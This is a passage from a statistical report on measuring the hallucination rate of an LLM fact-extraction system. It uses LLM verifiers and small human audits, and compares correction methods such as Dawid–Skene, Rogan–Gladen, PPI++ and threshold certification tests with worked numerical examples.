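
The verifiers agree more often in the second case but together catch fewer errors, so a developer who uses agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse pair.

Shared misses also make the facts that both verifiers accept less reliable than they seem. If the wrong flags are independent, both verifiers accept about 8,574 supported facts. With 20 shared misses, 0.23% of the facts accepted by both would be unsupported. With 80, the share would be 0.92%, only slightly below the 1.1% for a single verifier. No voting rule or disagreement measure can find those 80 facts, because neither verifier flags them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a measure of disagreement, is zero for every unanimous panel,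 including those that are wrong.

### Estimating error rates without human labels

Some statistical methods try to estimate the verifiers' errors from their verdicts alone. They resemble a method ecologists use to count fish, in which they mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose people have removed all the wrong flags, so that each verifier has 400 correct ones. If the second verifier flagged 320 of the 400 errors the first one found, it seems to catch 80% of all errors, which gives an estimated total of 400 / 0.80 = 500. This estimate is correct when the verifiers' misses are independent. But if both verifiers miss the same 80 of the 500 errors, the second one flags 380 of the 400 the first one found. Its sensitivity then seems to be 95%, and the estimated total is 421. The verifiers have found 420 errors between them, so they seem to have missed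 only one when they have missed 80.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, needs no human labels. It is a latent class model, which treats the true status of each fact as an unobserved class. The method starts with a guess about which facts are unsupported, for example from a majority vote. It estimates each verifier's sensitivity and specificity from that guess, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

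With two classes, the method needs at least three verifiers. Three verifiers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, from "all flag" to "all accept". The shares of facts with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the hallucination rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. The calculation works only under conditional independence, meaning that among facts with the same true status, one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Without this assumption, there are more unknowns than independent shares.

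Suppose three verifiers each have the usual sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%. All three miss the same 80 facts, but their errors are otherwise independent. With the expected counts, the Dawid–Skene solution is:

| | True value | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 500 | 421 |
| Hallucination rate | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Sensitivity of each verifier | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity of each verifier | 95% | 95% |

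The method counts nearly all of the 80 shared misses as supported facts, because all three verifiers accept them. Its solution also reproduces the proportions of all eight patterns exactly, so checking the model's fit to the data does not reveal the error.

Real verdicts show similar problems. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than majority vote at 72.0%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated ratings by the same model and found that they were never conditionally independent. On one version of the benchmark, ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones. Fitting a standard latent class model to such ratings gives error rates that are too low and intervals that are too narrow.

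Other models allow judges' errors to be linked, for example because some items are hard for all of them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) treats Dawid–Skene as a special case of a broader family that allows such links, but a model of this kind still has to assume what form the dependence takes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows any form of dependence, since language models share training data and methods. The verdicts then generally limit the true rate to a range, not a single value.

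Vossler and colleagues examined what verdicts can reveal without labels, even with unlimited data. They assume that a judge has the same error probabilities for every system and does better than guessing. With two possible verdicts, the flag-rate equation is then a rising line, so a system with a higher flag rate must also have a higher hallucination rate. The rates themselves remain unknown, because many different lines fit the same flag rates. For two systems with flag rates of 8.75% and 20%, all of these are possible:

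| Sensitivity | Specificity | Hallucination rate, system A | Hallucination rate, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.25% | 0% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 100% | 43.75% | 100% |

Adding judges doesn't solve this problem in Vossler and colleagues' analysis, which seems to contradict Dawid–Skene. Their analysis uses only how often each judge gives each verdict. Dawid–Skene also uses which judges agree on which items, and gets the missing information by assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

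The paper also proves that two judges can rank at least four systems if each judge's errors are the same for every system except itself. With three or more grades, such as "supported", "partly supported" and "unsupported", even the order of two systems may be impossible to determine. The proof starts with two systems that have the same true average score, then changes the judge's assumed error probabilities slightly in either direction. Both changes fit the observed grades, but one puts the first system ahead and the other puts the second ahead.

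A verifier's errors can differ between systems because of family preference, reliance on memory or shared misreading, so even the result for two verdicts may not hold in practice. Researchers can test for such differences with human labels, but not with more verdicts from the same models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* also recommends collecting more human labels instead of more ratings when the goal is to estimate an overall rate and the model separates the two classes poorly.

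## Correcting the hallucination rate with the audit

The auditor can estimate the hallucination rate by combining the human labels from the audit with the verifier's verdicts on all the facts. In the example, people have labelled 100 random facts and the verifier has checked 10,000. Several formulas can combine the labels and verdicts, and they differ greatly in precision. The best-known one is less precise here than ignoring the verifier and using the share of the 100 labelled facts that are unsupported.

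### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flag-rate equation gives the flag rate for a known hallucination rate. To solve it for h, subtract the flags that the verifier would raise even if every fact were supported, then divide by Youden's J:

h = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For the verifier in the example, the correction gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 5%, the true rate.

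That calculation uses the verifier's exact error rates. An auditor has only estimates, and small mistakes in specificity matter a great deal:

| Specificity used | Sensitivity used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (true) | 80% (true) | 5.0% |
| 93% | 80% | 2.4% |
| 97% | 80% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 70% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 90% | 4.4% |

A two-point error in specificity changes the corrected hallucination rate by about half, while a ten-point error in sensitivity changes it by less than one percentage point. The audit of 100 facts put specificity between 88% and 98%. The corrected rate is almost 9% at the upper end of that range and negative at the lower end.

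A negative result means that the verifier wrongly flagged a larger share of the supported facts in the audit than it flagged overall. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for such corrections, warns that the formula does not work when the flag rate is below 1 − specificity or above sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it works only for flag rates between 5% and 80%. In the example, about one in twenty random audits of 100 facts would give a negative rate by chance. Lee and colleagues' code sets negative rates to zero, but that zero is not evidence that the system never hallucinates.

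The formula also fails when J is 0, because it then divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the hallucination rate without requiring the verifier's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the flag rate on all the facts and adds the average, over the audited facts, of the human label minus the verdict. An unsupported label or a flag counts as 1, and a supported label or an acceptance counts as 0.

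In the typical audit of 100 facts, the verifier missed one unsupported fact (a difference of +1) and wrongly flagged five supported ones (−1 each). The other 94 differences are zero. The average difference is therefore −4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8.75% − 4% = 4.75%.

This method is right on average for any verifier, however bad, if the audit is a random sample of the same facts. The average difference in the audit estimates the hallucination rate minus the flag rate, so adding the flag rate gives an estimate of the hallucination rate.

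But the differences between the verdicts and the true labels can vary more than the labels themselves. In the full set, the verifier is wrong about 575 facts, while only 500 facts are unsupported, so the average difference is slightly harder to estimate from 100 facts than the hallucination rate itself. Roughly, plain prediction-powered inference improves on a simple count only if the verifier makes fewer mistakes than the extractor.

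A later version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the verifier a weight w:

estimate = unsupported share in the audit + w × (flag rate on all facts − flag rate in the audit).

A weight of 0 gives the simple count of human labels, and a weight of 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference. The expression in brackets shows whether the audit happened to include too many or too few flagged facts. In the typical audit, 9% of facts are flagged, compared with 8.75% overall, so its count of unsupported facts is probably a little too high.

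How far to lower it depends on how much more often flagged facts are unsupported than accepted ones. The best weight is

w = flag precision − miss rate among accepted facts.

In the full set, this difference is 0.457 − 0.011 = 0.446. The auditor has to estimate it from the audit, which gives 4/9 − 1/91 = 0.433. The estimated hallucination rate is 5% + 0.433 × (8.75% − 9%) = 4.9%.

Weighting the results by verdict, as in separate audits of flagged and accepted facts, gives exactly the same answer: 0.0875 × 4/9 + 0.9125 × 1/91 = 4.9%. An auditor with a random sample can therefore use this simpler formula without calculating w.

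### Correction can be worse than counting

All the methods give similar results for a typical audit. They differ when chance makes the audit unrepresentative:

| Audit of 100 facts | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: flags 4 of 5 unsupported and 5 of 95 supported facts | 5.00% | 4.67% | 4.75% | 4.89% |
| More wrong flags: 4 of 5 and 8 of 95 | 5.00% | 0.46% | 1.75% | 3.95% |
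| More unsupported facts: 6 of 8 and 5 of 92 | 8.00% | 4.77% | 5.75% | 6.82% |

Three extra wrong flags in the audit bring the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the hallucination rate close to zero, because the auditor concludes that almost all flags on the full set are false alarms. Three extra unsupported facts have little effect on that estimate but raise the human count by three points. In both cases, the PPI++ estimate falls between the other two.

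The standard errors show how these effects balance over many audits. Write n for the number of audited facts, N for the number the verifier checked, and f for the flag rate. For a random audit, the standard errors are:

- Human labels alone: √[h(1 − h) / n].
- Rogan–Gladen: √[f(1 − f) / N + (1 − h) × specificity × (1 − specificity) / n + h × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n] / J.
- Plain prediction-powered inference: √[f(1 − f) / N + (share of wrong verdicts − (f − h)²) / n].
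- PPI++: √[h(1 − h) / n × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))], where r is the correlation between verdicts and labels and r² = h(1 − h)J² / [f(1 − f)].

With 100 labels and 10,000 verdicts, they come to:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent number of random human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 | 50 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.4 | 83 |
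| PPI++ | 1.8 | 150 |

Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction here loses as much precision as discarding half of the labels. Running the verifier on a million facts instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 3.10 to 3.07 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. With PPI++, those labels give the precision of about 150, or closer to 140 after accounting for the need to estimate the weight from the same small audit.

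The value of the same verifier changes with the hallucination rate. For an audit of 100 facts and 10,000 verdicts, the equivalent numbers of human labels are:

| True hallucination rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 20 | 111 |
| 5% | 50 | 83 | 150 |
| 20% | 126 | 196 | 226 |
| 50% | 132 | 205 | 232 |

In every row, PPI++ is worth exactly 100 labels more than Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the audit only to measure the verifier, while PPI++ also uses the number of audited facts that were unsupported. In large samples, PPI++ is equivalent to averaging the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the human count, with more weight on the more precise of the two. In the example, the human count gets two thirds of the weight.

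The Rogan–Gladen correction remains useful when the share of unsupported facts in the audit is not a good estimate of the share in the full set, for instance because the labeled facts come from another system. The other methods need a random sample of the facts being measured.

### Proofs and tests of efficiency

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking of the three corrections holds whenever the random audit is large and the verifier is better than guessing but not perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest possible variance, plain prediction-powered inference has a larger one, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest. Maximum likelihood, a standard method that finds the values of the hallucination rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the data together, is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

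In their simulations, Chen and colleagues generated 2,000 items at a time and labelled 20, 100 or 200 of them. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, which is 0.2 in this case, so every sampling error becomes five times larger.

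PPI++ is no longer always the best method when a judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that grades answers from 1 to 3. When the real difference in quality between grades 2 and 3 was much larger than between 1 and 2, estimating the average quality separately for each grade was more precise than PPI++, which treats the steps as equal. A verifier with grades such as "supported", "partly supported" and "unsupported" could have the same problem. The auditor can avoid it by calculating the unsupported share for each grade and weighting each share by the number of facts with that grade.

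Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes. The judges' J ranged from about 0.14 to 0.46. In each of 1,000 repetitions, a random tenth of the votes served as the audit. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

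| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval of that width gives almost no information about which model people prefer. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use only the 41 to 49 human votes in each audit. Those votes would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide under the normal approximation. With judges this weak, even the best correction seems to have added nothing to the human votes.

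In the summary of its conference version, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes methods like prediction-powered inference as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. The exceptions can't come from large random audits, where the paper proves that these methods are more reliable. They are more likely to arise in small audits, or when the audit and the full set differ.

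### An interval for the corrected rate

Rogan and Gladen also proposed a confidence interval in 1978, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Some common alternatives treat sensitivity and specificity as known, which ignores the largest source of uncertainty in a small audit.

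Lee and colleagues recommend an improved interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. The steps below give the interval's formula in this report's terms, with numbers from the typical audit of 100 facts.

1. Add one flagged and one accepted fact to the audited unsupported facts, and do the same for the supported ones. Sensitivity becomes 5/7 = 71.4% and specificity becomes 91/97 = 93.8%. This prevents an audit without any errors from suggesting that the verifier is perfect.
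2. Add 1.92 flagged and 1.92 accepted facts to the 10,000 verdicts, which gives a flag rate of 8.77%. (The number 1.92 is half the square of 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% interval.)
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the adjusted values, which gives 4.0%.
4. Calculate the standard error as √[f(1 − f) / N + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / s + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / u] / J. Here u and s are the numbers of unsupported and supported facts after the additions, 7 and 97, and N is 10,003.84. The result is 3.8 points.
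5. Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [h × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / u − (1 − h) × specificity × (1 − specificity) / s]. This adds 0.4 points and moves the centre to 4.4%.
6. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

The interval runs from 0% to 11.8%. The exact interval for the human labels alone was narrower, from 1.6% to 11.3%.

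For PPI++, Chen and colleagues calculate the interval on the log-odds scale so that it can't include negative rates. In the typical audit, the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.8%. The same calculation using only the human labels gives 2.1% to 11.5%, so the verifier narrows the interval by about a fifth. This modest gain depends on a single missed fact among the 91 accepted ones. If people find no missed facts, the formula sets the miss rate to zero, which makes the interval too narrow.

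Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations of a judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, as defined in this report. The judge checked 1,000 items, and the audit used 100 unsupported and 100 supported items. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates between 0% and 100%. Intervals around the uncorrected flag rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every rate.

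That result shows that the intervals accurately reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, but they can still be wide. At a hallucination rate of 5%, the formula gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points for this judge. Estimating the rate by counting the unsupported facts among 200 random labels would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

### Choosing how many facts of each kind to label

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between unsupported and supported facts. In the terms used here, it is

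unsupported labels / supported labels ≈ [flag rate / (1 − flag rate)] × √[(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − specificity)].

The auditor first collects a pilot sample, for example ten facts of each kind, to estimate the two error rates. The formula then uses these estimates to set the final number of facts of each kind. In simulations, this gave shorter intervals than splitting the sample equally.

For the verifier in the example, the ratio is 0.096 × 2 = 0.19, or about 16 unsupported and 84 supported facts out of 100. This split gives a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 for an equal split. But a random audit, with about 5 unsupported and 95 supported facts, also gives 3.1. The rule assumes a verifier so accurate that the flag rate is close to the hallucination rate. Here the flag rate is much higher, so the rule gives too many unsupported facts. The best split, about 9 to 91, would lower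 the standard error only to 3.05.

A more serious difficulty is that people would have to label about 320 random facts to find 16 unsupported ones, and taking those 16 from the flagged facts instead would bias the measured sensitivity. The rule therefore suits people who already have many labelled facts and want to choose which to run through a new verifier.

### When the Rogan–Gladen correction beats a simple count

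Lee and colleagues work out when their corrected estimate is more precise than spending the same labels on a simple count. For a large audit and an unlimited number of verdicts, the condition is

h(1 − h) × J² > (1 − h) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + h × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity).

In the example, the left side is 0.027 and the right side is 0.053, so the simple count is better. At a hallucination rate of 5%, a verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 95.8% on both. If sensitivity stays at 80%, specificity has to rise to about 97.8%.

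Lee and colleagues then checked whether current models meet the condition. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, predicted human votes on Chatbot Arena in comparisons involving an older model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough, although the researchers note that the stronger judges came closer. They also tested four judges on comparisons involving GPT-4 in AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition there but had failed on Chatbot Arena, so the result depended on the task as well as the judge.

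Neither benchmark involves checking facts against a source. People often disagree about which answer they prefer, and a judge can't predict a vote that depends on personal taste. A document verifier with clear labelling rules may do better on both kinds of error, but its rarer class is also much less common than the rarer class in these comparisons, which makes the condition harder to meet.

A judge below the threshold in the Chatbot Arena result can still be useful. The condition is equivalent to r² > 0.5, and at r² = 0.5 PPI++ already makes an estimate from 100 labels as precise as one from 200 labels alone. Below that, PPI++ still improves the estimate with any verifier whose verdicts carry information, provided that the audit is large enough to estimate the weight well.

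The Chatbot Arena data also show that a correction can add more noise than the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their share of human votes and tested how often each method recovered the exact order. They used 100 random splits, with a tenth of the votes as the audit:

| Judge | Correct order without correction | Correct order with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
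| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |

GPT-4.1's errors barely affected the order, so the correction mostly added sampling error. When the audit used 40% of the votes instead of 10%, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the share of correct orders from 61% to 75%.

Lee and colleagues extend the correction to verifiers with more than two grades. Instead of two error rates, the auditor estimates how often each true grade receives each possible verdict, then solves the resulting equations together. In a simulation with six grades, 1,000 items and 200 labels, the verifier avoided the extreme grades and gave the lowest grade to about 40 items, when the true number was 50. The corrected number averaged 54, but the corrected counts varied considerably more from one simulation to the next. Rare grades also need enough labelled examples of their own, so in a small audit it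 is often better to merge grades before the correction.

### How much a verifier can add

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. With a random audit, no unbiased method that uses only the labels and yes-or-no verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by more than

1 / (1 − r²).

In the example, r² is 0.335, so even with unlimited verdicts, 100 labels can give at most the precision of 150 labels alone. PPI++ reaches this limit when the best weight is known, so another formula wouldn't do better.

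Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the models judging them. If a judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, then r² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at best double the effective number of human labels.

For extracted facts, the evaluated model's score is the share of supported facts. The condition therefore means that the verifier agrees with people no more often than a program that accepts every fact would. In the example, the verifier agrees with people on 94.25% of facts and the program does on 95%, so the limit applies.

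The condition is met whenever at least half of the verifier's flags are wrong. The verifier's mistakes are its misses plus its wrong flags, and the unsupported facts are its misses plus its correct flags. Since the misses count toward both totals, the mistakes are at least as numerous as the unsupported facts whenever the wrong flags are at least as numerous as the correct ones. Such a verifier can at best double the value of the labels. In the cardiology pipeline that Masimov and colleagues audited, flag precision was 47%, so more than half of the flags were wrong.

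The limit of two follows from the variance of the labels, where each unsupported fact counts as 1 and each supported fact as 0. In a group where a share x of the facts is unsupported, the variance is x(1 − x), which is at least x/2 if x is no more than half. When flag precision is at most 50% and flagged facts are more often unsupported than accepted ones, x is no more than half in both the flagged and the accepted group, so the average variance within the groups is at least h/2. Without the verdicts, the variance is h(1 − h), which is less than h. Knowing the verdicts therefore removes less than half of the variance, and the auditor still needs more than half as many labels.

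A verifier that makes fewer mistakes than the extractor can do better. Dorner and colleagues show that if the verifier makes a fraction e as many mistakes as the extractor, prediction-powered inference with the best weight can make each label worth at most 2/e labels. For each label to be worth ten, the verifier must make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the extractor. At a hallucination rate of 5%, it can be wrong on at most 1% of all facts.

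A verifier can agree with people on most facts and still not improve the estimate of the hallucination rate. Suppose 5% of facts are unsupported and a program flags a random 5% without reading the source. Its flag rate equals the hallucination rate and it agrees with people on 90.5% of facts, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs (r² = 0), so even the best correction gains nothing from them. The auditor wouldn't know that the flag rate was correct, and checking it would take as many labels as measuring the hallucination rate from scratch.

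Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible gains for several models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills. The gains stayed below a factor of two, and often far below it, especially on MMLU, except when strong judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may achieve larger gains on the same questions. The limit itself depends only on how the models' mistakes compare, not on their generation.

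The condition might not apply to document verifiers if checking a fact is much easier than extracting it, and Dorner and colleagues name easy judging tasks as an exception. But error rates from public benchmarks suggest that some verifiers are well below the limit when the hallucination rate is low. For example, if Reader A had the same error rates as in Hobbs and Hinson's test and the extractor hallucinated 5% of the time, only a quarter of Reader A's flags would be correct, and 100 labels used with the verifier would be worth about 116 without it. The verifier may do better on ordinary documents.

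In the example, raising the verifier's specificity helps more than raising its sensitivity. With specificity at 95% and sensitivity at 80%, 100 labels combined with the verifier's judgments can give an estimate as precise as one from up to 150 labels alone. Raising specificity to 99% increases that limit to 270, while raising sensitivity to 100% instead increases it only to 195.

A verifier that reports a probability can also improve the estimate more than one that answers yes or no, because the probability separates doubtful facts from clear ones. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. Using the probability it gave to each answer improved precision for every model they evaluated, but the gain remained below a factor of two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate than the judge.

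The limit applies only when people label a random sample. Sampling flagged and accepted facts separately can exceed it. In the example, 200 labels sampled this way gave an estimate as precise as about 495 random ones would. The verdicts therefore help more when the auditor uses them to choose which facts people check than when they are used only to correct the result afterwards.

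## Bounding the rate when the audit is small

A corrected hallucination rate is an estimate, so the true rate may well be higher. A customer or regulator may want a guarantee instead, such as an upper bound that is too low in at most 5% of audits. Even a small audit can provide such a bound, but the bound may be twice the estimate.

### Bounds without labels on accepted facts

Suppose people check all 875 flagged facts in the example and find 400 unsupported, but check none of the 9,125 accepted facts. The hallucination rate is 400 / 10,000 = 4% if every accepted fact is supported, and 9,525 / 10,000 = 95% if none is. Any rate in this range is possible because the audit doesn't limit how many unsupported facts the verifier accepted.

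Assuming that the verifier does at least as well as guessing narrows this range. Accepted facts are then no more likely to be unsupported than flagged ones, so the hallucination rate can't exceed the flag precision of 46%. A range of 4% to 46% is still too wide for most purposes, so people need to label some accepted facts.

### A bound from two audits

The audit of 100 flagged and 100 accepted facts, which found 46 and one of them unsupported, gave an estimate of 4.9%. The auditor can turn the exact 95% intervals for the two groups into a bound as follows:

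1. For 46 out of 100 flagged facts, the interval runs from 36.0% to 56.3%.
2. For one out of 100 accepted facts, it runs from 0.03% to 5.45%.
3. Weighting the lower ends by the size of each group gives 0.0875 × 0.360 + 0.9125 × 0.0003 = 3.2%.
4. Weighting the upper ends in the same way gives 0.0875 × 0.563 + 0.9125 × 0.0545 = 9.9%.

If both intervals contain their true values, the hallucination rate must be between 3.2% and 9.9%. Each interval excludes its true value in at most 5% of audits, so at least one interval fails in at most 10% of audits, and the combined range has at least 90% confidence. Using two 97.5% intervals instead raises the confidence to at least 95% but widens the range to between 3.0% and 10.7%.

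Someone who needs only an upper bound can use the 9.9% unchanged. Each upper end is too low in at most 2.5% of audits, so "at most 9.9%" holds with at least 95% confidence.

The standard-error formula for separate audits gives a much narrower interval, from 3.0% to 6.9%, but its upper end depends on a single missed fact. If the true miss rate were 4%, the hallucination rate would be about 7.7%, above this interval, but a sample of 100 accepted facts would contain at most one missed fact about 9% of the time.

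The exact bound, however, is wider than necessary because it allows for large sampling errors in the same direction in both samples. If people instead label 200 facts from the whole list and find 10 unsupported, the exact interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Sampling the two groups separately gives a better estimate here, but combining their intervals in this simple way gives a higher upper bound.

Most of the interval's width comes from the accepted facts. Labelling the other 775 flagged facts would lower the upper bound only from 9.9% to about 9.0%. Labelling 100 more accepted facts and finding one more miss would lower it to 8.2%.

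### What a clean sample proves

An audit of accepted facts may find no errors at all. If the true miss rate is m, a random sample of n accepted facts contains no misses with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate at which this probability is 5%, or

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To put the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, auditors need to check 299 facts and find all of them supported, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

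| Accepted facts labelled, all supported | Upper 95% limit for the miss rate | Chance of a clean sample if the miss rate is 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 72% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

These are one-sided limits. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, because only half of the 5% risk is on that side.

A verifier can meet the 1% target and still have misses in its audit sample. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, only 22% of samples of 299 accepted facts would contain no misses. An auditor who wants to allow for one miss needs to label 473 facts, or 628 to allow for two.

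A sample with no misses also provides little evidence about sensitivity when few facts are unsupported. If the same audit had found no misses, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, but the two-sided interval for the miss rate would still extend to 3.6%, which allows a hallucination rate of up to 8.2%. If flag precision were also at the lower end of its interval, the verifier would catch only 49% of the unsupported facts.

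The limit of 3/n assumes that the facts are independent and the labels are correct. If the sampled facts come from a few documents and the design effect is 1.9, 299 clean facts are as informative as about 157 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.9%. If the annotators recognise only 80% of the misses, the limit for 299 independent facts rises from 1% to 1.25%.

### Testing whether the rate is below a threshold

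A buyer may require a hallucination rate below a fixed threshold, such as 10%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that combines a small human audit with many verdicts. The test starts from the hypothesis that the system's true rate is at or above the threshold, and certifies the system only if the flag rate is too low to fit that hypothesis. The auditor chooses the acceptable risk of certifying a system that doesn't meet the requirement, usually 5%.

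For a threshold t, the test works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of facts, which gives estimates of the verifier's sensitivity and specificity.
2. The flag-rate equation gives the expected flag rate of a system exactly at the threshold: F = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).
3. The auditor subtracts a margin for sampling error to get the critical value: F − 1.645 × √[F(1 − F) / N + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / u + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / s]. Here N is the number of verdicts, u and s are the numbers of unsupported and supported facts in the audit, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a 5% risk.
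4. The system passes if its observed flag rate is below the critical value.

In the typical audit of 100 random facts, the estimated sensitivity was 4/5 and the estimated specificity was 90/95. At a threshold of 10%, the expected flag rate is 12.7% and the margin is 4.5 points, so the critical value is 8.2%. The observed flag rate of 8.75% is above that value, so the system fails the test even though its true hallucination rate is half the threshold.

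Other tests reach different conclusions from the same audit:

| Test at a threshold of 10% | Observed value | Must be below | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, with error rates estimated from the audit | 8.75% | 8.2% | No |
| Flag rate, with error rates known exactly | 8.75% | 12.0% | Yes |
| Human labels alone, normal approximation | 5.0% | 5.1% | Yes |
| Human labels alone, exact calculation | 5.0% | 5.0% | No |
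| PPI++ | 4.9% | 7.0% | Yes |

Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the difference in power between a test with known error rates and one that must use estimates of them. In this example, the gap determines the outcome, and as with the Rogan–Gladen correction, more verdicts would hardly help.

The two tests that use only human labels give different results because the normal approximation is slightly too lenient here. A system with a true rate of 10% would produce five or fewer unsupported facts in 5.8% of audits, which exceeds the permitted 5%. The exact test therefore allows at most four, and the example system passes it 44% of the time. With 200 random labels, the exact test allows 12, and the system passes about 80% of the time.

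#### When human labels alone are stronger

Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, their test is more likely to certify a good system than human labels alone if and only if

J² > [t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / h + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / (1 − h)] / [h(1 − h)].

In the example, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 1.53, so the human labels alone are stronger. The verifier-based test would need about 2.7 times as many labels to match them. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would still be weaker even at perfect specificity, because the two sides would then be 0.64 and 0.67.

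When the true rate is close to the threshold, this condition is the same as the one Lee and colleagues derived for the Rogan–Gladen correction. This is expected, since both methods use the human labels only to measure the verifier.

#### The guarantee and the experiments

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the error risk to the chosen 5% plus approximation errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√u and 1/√s, although they promise in the abstract to control the risk in finite samples. With only five unsupported facts in the audit, the 1/√u error may be considerable. The formula also treats an error rate as exactly known if the verifier makes no mistakes of that kind in the audit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest exact intervals as a future improvement.

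Their simulations used a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. Fewer than 5% of failing systems passed the test, even when the judge wrongly flagged half or more of the correct items. When the judge had 95% sensitivity and specificity, the test recognised good systems far more often than human labels alone did. This advantage disappeared when specificity fell to 50%.

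Feng and colleagues also tested two small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and they tested the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an older chat model. The results broadly followed the theory, but tests based on prediction-powered inference usually identified more of the good systems than their method did. They accept this loss of power because their method shows how the judge's errors affect the decision. An auditor who only needs the decision therefore has a reason to prefer PPI++, provided that the audit is large enough for PPI++'s own normal approximation to hold.

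Two of their examples show that an unlucky audit can make either kind of test give the wrong result. In one, a hate speech classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets, so it should have failed a test with a 30% error threshold. In one audit of 25 tweets, the judge wrongly flagged nine of the 17 that the classifier had got right. This raised the flag rate expected of a classifier at the 30% threshold to 67%. The observed flag rate was only 44.7%, so the judge-based test wrongly certified the classifier, while the test using only human labels did not.

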